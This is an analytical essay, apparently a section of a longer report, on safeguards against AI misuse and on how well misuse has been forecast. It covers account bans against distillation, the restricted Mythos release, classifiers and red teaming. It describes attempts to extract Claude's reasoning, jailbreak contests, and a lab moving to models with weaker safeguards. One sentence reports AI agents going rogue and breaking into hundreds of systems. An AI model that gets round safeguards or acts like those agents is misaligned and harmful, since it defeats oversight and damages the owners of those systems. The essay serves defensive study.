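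In April 2020, for example, WhatsApp introduced a rate limit that let users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already gone through a long chain of people. It reported that the number of such messages fell by 70%. That figure includes harmless jokes as well as rumours, so it measures the limit's effect on forwarding, not on harm.

Logs deter people only if someone reads them. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied a hospital where software had flagged 444 employees for opening patients' records without authorisation. Among those who received a warning email, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of those who received none. Culbertson co-founded a company that sells such software, so he had an interest in the result, but the difference is very large. This suggests that a quick response could deter many of the police officers who look up former partners, even if they enter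 false reasons for their searches.

Bans alone are a weak deterrent when accounts are cheap. At its peak, Alibaba's distillation campaign sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 fraudulent accounts, roughly 850 per account. If each account cost a hypothetical $10 and lasted one day, it would add just over a cent to the cost of each request. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all those accounts together, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

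Copiers also learn from what a service blocks. One company sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Claude now summarises its reasoning, so a copier gains less even when a request gets through.

### Restricted release: Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders instead of putting it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

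An attacker with the same model could have found these flaws too. Anthropic expected other developers to soon have models this capable, and it wanted defenders to repair important software first.

The programme, Project Glasswing, began with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose code many others rely on. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited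 in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A week later, Anthropic released the next version as Claude Mythos 5 for the vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for general sale. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for a reward found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets around the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch an attacker before large-scale use.

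Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, and defenders have been able to apply for one of them since October. To test a system, "red teams" attack it with its owner's permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
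| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, as the US government helps with the review |

Glasswing's members are moving to the third level. Applicants must prove who they are and describe their work, and most must let Anthropic keep their data for safety monitoring. Firms that want to use the model for clients need separate approval. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

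The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is also open to vetted life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for the Preview after the free credits, so vetting is now a bigger obstacle than price.

Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of Mythos. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because few people had access. The breach through a contractor on the Preview's first day also showed that outsiders can get past the vetting.

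The benefit to defenders is also disputed. Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). But attackers can still exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by early November, with only 217 (0.6%) marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

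KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The count leaves out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software, so the true number of repairs is unknown and probably much higher than 217. For volunteer-run projects, though, the count supports Anthropic's view that checking and repairing flaws has become harder than finding them. A head start helps these projects only if someone pays for that work. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

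### Why open weights rule out later correction

Anthropic could keep changing the terms for these models because it still controlled access to them. On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed worried about a jailbreak, which the company considered minor. To comply, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer that day, and it later restored both.

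A developer that has published a model's weights could not have obeyed such an order, because it can't recall the downloaded copies. Anyone who misuses a copy pays only for computing and faces no ban from the developer. Publishing a safer version doesn't help, because abusers can keep the old one.

An open-weight developer therefore has to judge the danger correctly before release, when the evidence is weakest. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer could offer a model through an API first and publish the weights after seeing how people misuse it. That would delay the benefits of open research but allow at least one round of corrections.

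### Changing the operator's incentives

An operator that profits from harm has little reason to adopt any of these measures, so its own rewards may need to change too. One option is a paired metric, which lets a team improve one number only if another doesn't get worse. Andrew Grove, who later ran the chip maker Intel, recommended this in *High Output Management* (1983). For example, a manager judged on keeping inventory low should also be judged on shortages. A chatbot team might have to show that a change increases return visits without increasing flattery or harmful advice.

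When a rule allows one metric to improve only if another doesn't get worse, it is crucial which metric the rule protects. Facebook had a rule somewhat like this when its staff proposed reducing the spread of false posts, but that rule protected engagement. The reverse rule would have let the company raise engagement only if false posts didn't spread further.

A paired metric can still miss harm to a minority. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are especially vulnerable, and an update raises the share of them who get harmful advice from 5% to 30%. The rate across all users rises by only half a percentage point, so the update would pass a rule that allows an increase of one point. The company should therefore also apply the limit to vulnerable groups separately. A test may also find "no significant worsening" because it is too small to detect any. The company should decide in advance how much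 worsening it would accept, and run a test large enough to rule out anything worse.

Unless pay and promotion reward safety work, staff will treat it as a distraction. In one of Vallor's invented companies, managers must record useful contributions to risk meetings in performance reviews. Paying staff for each risk they report would encourage long lists of trivial ones, so it is better to reward risks that a second person confirms. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security in 2024, after a government board criticised its handling of a Chinese intrusion. The company hasn't shown how much this improved security.

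Removing a harmful bonus may be simpler than adding a good one. Wells Fargo, an American bank, dropped its sales targets for branch staff in 2016 after employees had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. A later review found up to 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts.

Whoever decides on safety should also not have to meet a revenue target. Meta did the opposite when it limited how much revenue its advertiser-vetting team could cost the company. Research on banks offers some evidence for keeping the two responsibilities separate. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that American banks with stronger, more independent risk managers before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may simply have been more willing to hire powerful risk managers, so the comparison doesn't prove that independence caused the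 better results.

The evidence for independent audit is stronger, because it comes from a field experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which the researchers chose the auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most. An AI company that chooses and pays its own safety auditor has much the same arrangement as factories under Gujarat's usual system.

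### What the measures cost legitimate users

Safeguards inconvenience many honest people for every abuser they stop. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but if one session in 10,000 came from an attacker (an invented figure), a 5% rate would interrupt at least 499 sessions from other users for each attacker. Anthropic reduces this disruption by answering with a weaker model instead of refusing. Security professionals face more disruption because Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). They can apply for fewer restrictions, but high demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access beyond the two-week target.

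Verification also reduces privacy. Individual applicants must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. By default, customers using Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, although some are exempt and the company plans to let others store the data themselves. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for access to the unfiltered models. Stored identity documents can also become a target. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

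Restricted access also favours well-connected defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given access to about 200 by June, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. A small hospital without access faces the same attackers as a bank that has it. Foreign defenders also depend on American policy, as the June order showed.

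Sharing a model's results without sharing the model is a partial remedy. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a plan under which a hospital could use a security product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a suggested repair or an alert. The hospital's staff could not ask the model to write an attack. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Glasswing's partners can also pass their findings to other security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers. Both approaches spread the benefits, but Anthropic still decides who gets the model, and it earns money from the products.

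### When abusers go elsewhere

A safeguard may simply send abusers to another service. Suppose the voice-cloning company blocks the swindler completely, but a competitor's tool gives a 0.8% chance of success at the same cost and risk. The swindler earns $17 per call instead of $25 and keeps calling. The block prevents only a fifth of the scams that would have succeeded in the same number of calls.

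Displacement is not inevitable. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical crime prevention, such as better locks and street lighting, and found that crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the comparisons, while in 27% the benefits spread beyond the protected place or target. But moving elsewhere can be easier for someone misusing an AI model than for a burglar, because switching to another model may only require changing one line of code.

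The clearest AI case involves Zhipu, which wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing its own GLM 5.3. Its researchers wrote practice problems from public records of software flaws and tried to get Fable to solve them. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu stopped using the model. Its staff then switched to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they judged that both had weaker safeguards.

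Fable's safeguards therefore protected Fable, but it is unclear whether they reduced what Zhipu learned overall. Zhipu relied mostly on the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic had left one of these two alternatives open, because Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. A developer can avoid this by adding safeguards to its older models, or withdrawing them, when it releases a safer new one. It has no control over a competitor's models, but it can warn the competitor about the accounts and methods it has seen.

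## How accurate has foresight been?

A team that chooses safeguards before launch relies on its forecast of who will misuse the system and how. Experiments on tools that help people make such forecasts mostly measure how many harms people list. Checking whether people list the right ones requires comparing old predictions with later events.

### Experiments on listing harms

In 2023 and 2024, three research teams tested tools built on language models that were much weaker than today's.

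*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to list people an AI system might affect, and paired each with a type of error, such as wrongly rejecting a good job applicant. For each pair, the tool wrote an unfinished story, which GPT-3 and 98 paid online workers completed by describing the harm that would follow. Across five scenarios, including hiring, loans and medical diagnosis, they described 4,113 harms. The workers and the model described similar numbers of distinct harms but of different kinds, so using both gave more variety than using either alone.

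Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they thought they would have missed. They also warned that the tool has people sort through harms instead of thinking them up. Its design also steers people away from considering misuse. In pilot tests, when stories didn't specify how an organisation would use the system, both the workers and GPT-3 described bad uses of it. The researchers wanted descriptions of the consequences of errors, so they specified the use.

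*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that collected about 5,700 summaries of real harmful effects of technology, mostly from magazine articles. Nine computer scientists listed effects from memory and online searches, then added an average of seven more from this catalogue, though the extra time may explain part of the gain. In a second study, six researchers each found several effects relevant to their own projects, in under 15 minutes on average.

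Farsight works inside the software that people use to write instructions for a language model. It shows news about related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested it with 42 people who build AI applications. Participants first listed the harms of an email summariser without help. They then assessed another product with Farsight, with a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or with a written guide. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

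Farsight users listed 2.4 more harms at the end than at the start, and Farsight Lite users listed three more. The number barely changed for people who used the guide. Both versions of Farsight also prompted people to consider deliberate misuse more than the guide did.

Seven raters, four of them authors of the paper, judged how likely and how severe the harms were. The average ratings did not change significantly, but the raters agreed so little that a real change in quality could easily have been missed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

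More recent studies have tested stronger models, and teams instead of individuals. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people assessed two products, a chatbot companion and a program that allocates donated kidneys. AI help improved the assessments of the companion, as judged partly by how plausible and unusual the ideas were. It made little difference for kidney allocation, perhaps because that requires specialist knowledge. A developer worried about biological weapons or attacks on power grids would also need specialist knowledge.

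*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches new products with past incidents, using data on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. An AI judge preferred its recommendations to those of a generic system 86.2% of the time, and 85.3% of the time for products from the following twenty months. The judge assessed only whether an old incident seemed relevant to a newer product. It did not check whether the product later caused a similar harm, so the second figure is not evidence of successful prediction. Another AI model supplied the relevance scores used to train the system.

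### Why a longer list may not be a better forecast

None of these studies followed products after launch to see which harms occurred. If a team listed ten possible harms of a product without using a tool and 15 using one, and eight harms eventually occurred, a study like these would not show how many of the eight were on each list.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 10 | 15 |
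| Listed harms that occur | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the eight actual harms that the team listed | 50% | 62.5% |
| Share of the list that occurs | 40% | 33% |

The tool helps the team foresee one more real harm but also produces four more false leads. Using it is worthwhile if checking a lead takes an afternoon, but not if each lead requires a new safeguard. The tool would still have counted as a success in the experiments above if all five additions had been false leads.

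Tang and colleagues already have much of the data for a better test. They could give people only the incidents recorded up to October 2024, ask them to predict what would go wrong with particular products, and compare the predictions with the 1,688 incidents added since then. The test would still miss harms that nobody reported, and a company might prevent a predicted harm because of the warning.

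### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. He cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The study found that people offered more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, but it could not test whether those reasons were right, so it doesn't support the word "correctly".

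A later experiment tested something closer to the pre-mortem's purpose. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons. This is useful if teams are usually overconfident, but a method that lowers confidence in every plan, good or bad, would produce the same result.

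Participants in a pre-mortem also assume that they worried too little. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a version for AI forecasters that avoids this assumption. The model is told that the consensus forecast was badly wrong, then asked for one explanation in which the forecast was too high and another in which it was too low. A product team could likewise imagine both that it missed an abuse and that it spent a year guarding against one that never happened.

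### Red teaming

In red teaming, testers play the abuser and try to make the system do harm. If they succeed, they prove that the abuse is possible, but not that anyone will attempt it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because real abusers may have more time or better ideas. Microsoft tested its chatbot Tay before releasing it on Twitter in March 2016, but users had it posting racist messages within a day. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

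Anthropic provides one of the few direct comparisons between a red team and a larger crowd. In 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, the company opened a newer version to the public for a week, and 339 people attacked it. Four got through all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The newer version refused fewer harmless requests, so it may have been easier to break, but the result is a reason to be cautious when testers report finding nothing.

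Outsiders can rarely compare the abuses developers predicted with those users attempted. Govers and colleagues cite a review which found that non-disclosure agreements generally hide red-teaming practices, and note that some researchers call red-teaming "security theatre". Developers could answer this criticism by recording the abuses their testers predict and publishing, a year later, which ones users attempted.

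### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018) made some of the earliest detailed predictions of AI misuse. Its 26 authors, including Dario Amodei and Helen Toner, considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and to make attacks more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

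The table compares some of their scenarios with early well-documented cases.

| Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to impersonate people their victims know | In 2019, fraudsters reportedly copied an executive's voice and took €220,000 from a British energy firm |
| Fake videos show leaders saying things they never said | In March 2022, hackers posted a crude video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender |
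| AI automates much of a hacking campaign | In September 2025, Anthropic detected Chinese state hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations |
| Attackers copy a company's model by querying it | In 2026, American developers reported large distillation campaigns |
| An assassin sends a bomb into a ministry on a cleaning robot | No known case |

The predictions were mostly right in direction, but AI-enabled hacking took longer to arrive than the five-year horizon suggested. Precautions probably don't explain much of that delay, because models before about 2025 could not reliably carry out long attacks. The predictions are also hard to score because the scenarios were illustrations without probabilities, and some extended techniques that researchers had already demonstrated.

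The report's scenarios concentrated on crime, terrorism and politics, and sexual abuse was not prominent among them. Yet pornographic deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people) had begun spreading on Reddit a few months before the report came out. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as non-consensual pornography. This suggests that even a large group of experts can overlook what ordinary users are already doing when they concentrate on threats such as terrorism.

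A study of malicious use also leaves out AI systems that cause harm on their own, because it covers only human abusers. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that AI agents built by four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and public bodies.

### GPT-2 and the lessons of GPT-3

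OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version. It warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay can't explain much of this. In August, two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing, and no wave of fake news followed that release or OpenAI's own. A more likely reason is that GPT-2 was too unreliable to save propagandists much work. OpenAI's partners found that people rated the full model's news articles as only slightly more credible than those of the smaller version OpenAI had released in August.

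The warning was therefore wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about its successors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 49 sites filled with AI-written articles by May 2023 and more than 600 by December. The lag of about four years matters more to a developer deciding whether to delay a particular model than to a government deciding what to prepare for.

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API in 2020. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, the company said its early risk assessments had focused on influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It had since stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some it had not anticipated and others it had not expected to be so common. Examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist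 fantasies.

Precautions may explain part of the gap in this case. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live, and propagandists would have wanted to avoid that review. The company could also have missed careful operators, whose requests look like ordinary writing. In May 2024, it reported five influence operations that had used its models, none of which appeared to have gained a significant audience by doing so. The misuse OpenAI had feared arrived years late and had little effect at first, while spammers had misused the models early on.

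This is good evidence that a company should expect surprises even from its own product. OpenAI could respond to the spam because it controlled access to GPT-3 and could change the rules for using it. That is another argument for releasing a model through an API before publishing its weights.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024, about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum warned that AI-made content could disrupt elections in several large countries. Many politicians and journalists expected deepfakes to be widespread.

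Some of the predicted AI-made election misinformation did appear. In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI copy of President Biden's voice in automated calls that urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But such content was not as widespread as predicted. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

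Developers had taken precautions. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the presidential election. Some of those requests would have produced harmless jokes, and anyone determined to deceive voters could use an open-weight image model or Grok, which had few such restrictions. The refusals probably reduced the number of fakes, but they can't explain the whole difference.

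Low demand is a better explanation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that the makers of the others could have produced similar deceptions cheaply without AI, for example with a misleading caption or an edited clip. The forecasters had correctly judged what the technology could do but had overestimated its marginal risk, or how much it would add to existing tools.

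The lack of a proven effect on election results is weaker evidence that fakes had no effect than it seems. Although researchers can count viral videos, they can't easily detect a fake that circulated in private messages or persuaded a few thousand people not to vote.

### What threat reports can confirm

Companies' reports of detected misuse are now the main source for checking predictions. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers in late 2025 who used AI mostly to save time on research, deceptive messages and malware. In the spring, Google identified for the first time a criminal using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped to develop, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a summary by a Google analyst. CyberInsider says Google's September report described a criminal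 who used several AI agents to build and launch a large login-theft operation in less than six hours.

In November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". It described systems that scan software updates, work out which flaw each one repairs, and build an attack "all without human involvement" (Mancini, 2026, *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, The Hill). Google calls this level of threat Stage 5, a category that still allows for a human operator, so the attacks may be less independent than the announcement implies. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said the attackers were exploiting unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale, rather than using groundbreaking methods. This fits the 2018 prediction that AI would first make existing attacks cheaper.

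Google also sells products that defend against such attacks, and it publishes forecasts. In *Preparing for Threats to Come*, Greenberg (2025) introduced the company's predictions for 2026, which he said were based on observed trends. One was that attackers' use of AI would go from the exception to the norm. The November report seems to support this prediction, but Google had not specified what share of attacks would count as "the norm", and it is judging its own prediction with its own data.

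OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) explains why one company sees only part of what people misusing AI do. They typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other ordinary tools. A Chinese influence operator in the report also used more than one company's model. OpenAI can read what such a person asks ChatGPT, but not what they ask a competitor's chatbot or a model on their own computer.

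The known cases of misuse differ systematically from the unknown ones. Companies are more likely to catch careless abusers than careful ones, and they choose which cases to publish, as Anthropic did when it selected notable and novel ones for its September report. Google has a wider view than most because it also draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, but these overrepresent organisations that noticed an intrusion and could pay for help.

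Changes in reported cases over time can mislead too. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service one year and the company catches 5% of them, or 50. The next year, only 800 people misuse it, but better detection catches 10%, or 80. Reported cases would rise by 60% even though misuse fell by 20%. A threat report can therefore prove that a predicted abuse has happened, but not that an abuse is rare or that an unreported one has not occurred.

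### A forecast of AI-enabled terrorism

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* on 15 October 2026. The paper, whose authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack using cyber, biological or chemical means may occur.

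Casper told Pazzanese that a terrorist incident counts as a major event if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The authors took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. In general terms, they expect an attack in one of the areas that developers and government institutes already test for, and expect the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

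Publishing these predictions before the event makes them more useful than an explanation written afterwards, and the numerical thresholds leave less room for argument. But they describe what the first major attack will be like, so nobody can score them until one happens, and a government can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is.

The prediction about models is also fairly safe. It rules out only a closed model with good safeguards, and after an attack, critics would be quick to call the safeguards poor. To score it fairly, someone would have to decide now what counts as a good safeguard and how much help from a model makes an attack "AI-enabled". State of AI sets similar criteria for its prediction that an AI incident will lead NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. It distinguishes an emergency session from the scheduled debates that the UN already holds.

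Probabilities would make scoring more informative. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster does better only when right. Nine predictions about a single attack would still be a small sample, because one unexpected feature of the attack could make several of them wrong.

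Other specialists expect AI to help terrorists in less dramatic ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effects, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reported in December that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had already integrated AI into combat and daily operations.

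These accounts are compatible with the pre-mortem, but they describe harms that its definition of "major" excludes. Twenty attacks that each killed ten people would kill 200, yet none would count as major. A developer that used the nine predictions as its whole threat model could miss the combined harm of smaller attacks, much as the 2018 report overlooked sexual deepfakes.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe it was predictable. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each outcome had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average chance of 34%. Those who had been told the British won gave it 57%, even though he had asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

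The same bias can affect how people judge an AI developer after an incident. If the developer has listed 50 vague harms, one of them will probably resemble whatever happens, and critics will say the developer knew. Its defenders can point to the same list as proof of foresight. A dated list with specific predictions and probabilities makes both claims easier to check.

Debates about terrorism often rely on hindsight. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) cites the 9/11 Commission, which blamed a "failure of imagination" for the attacks. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues nearly the opposite, that officials in the late 1990s had imagined too many technological disasters, which helped distract them from the growing threat of Islamic extremism. To choose between these explanations, a historian would need to count the warnings that officials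 received at the time, including those about attacks that never came.

### The cost of false alarms

A precaution is worth taking when:

**chance of the abuse × harm that the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution**

Suppose a delay costs a developer $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the feared abuse occurred. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of abuse is above 5%. If the developer always delays when the chance is 10%, on average nine out of ten delays will prove unnecessary, but the ten together will cost $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm. Many false alarms are therefore compatible with good judgement, if the developer's 10% warnings come true about one time in ten.

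That condition is difficult to check. *Declare and Justify* (2024) pointed out that AI evaluators had no track record of predicting dangerous capabilities, and that there might be too few generations of models to build one before the dangers became real. Forecasters can build a record faster on smaller, more frequent events. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about less severe AI incidents and cybercrime losses as well as global catastrophes.

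False alarms also cause harms that aren't in the formula. They can lead some people to distrust genuine evidence. In August 2024, after months of warnings about deepfakes, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Repeated warnings can also make officials and staff less willing to listen to the next one, and time spent on an unlikely attack can't be spent on the fraud and harassment that users are already reporting.

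Foresight is difficult partly because people who are good at imagining disasters may not be good at judging how likely they are. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and that decision-makers receive the combined results. The writers can then include strange possibilities without arguing that they are likely, and an underwriter who gives every story a high probability will eventually have a record of being wrong.
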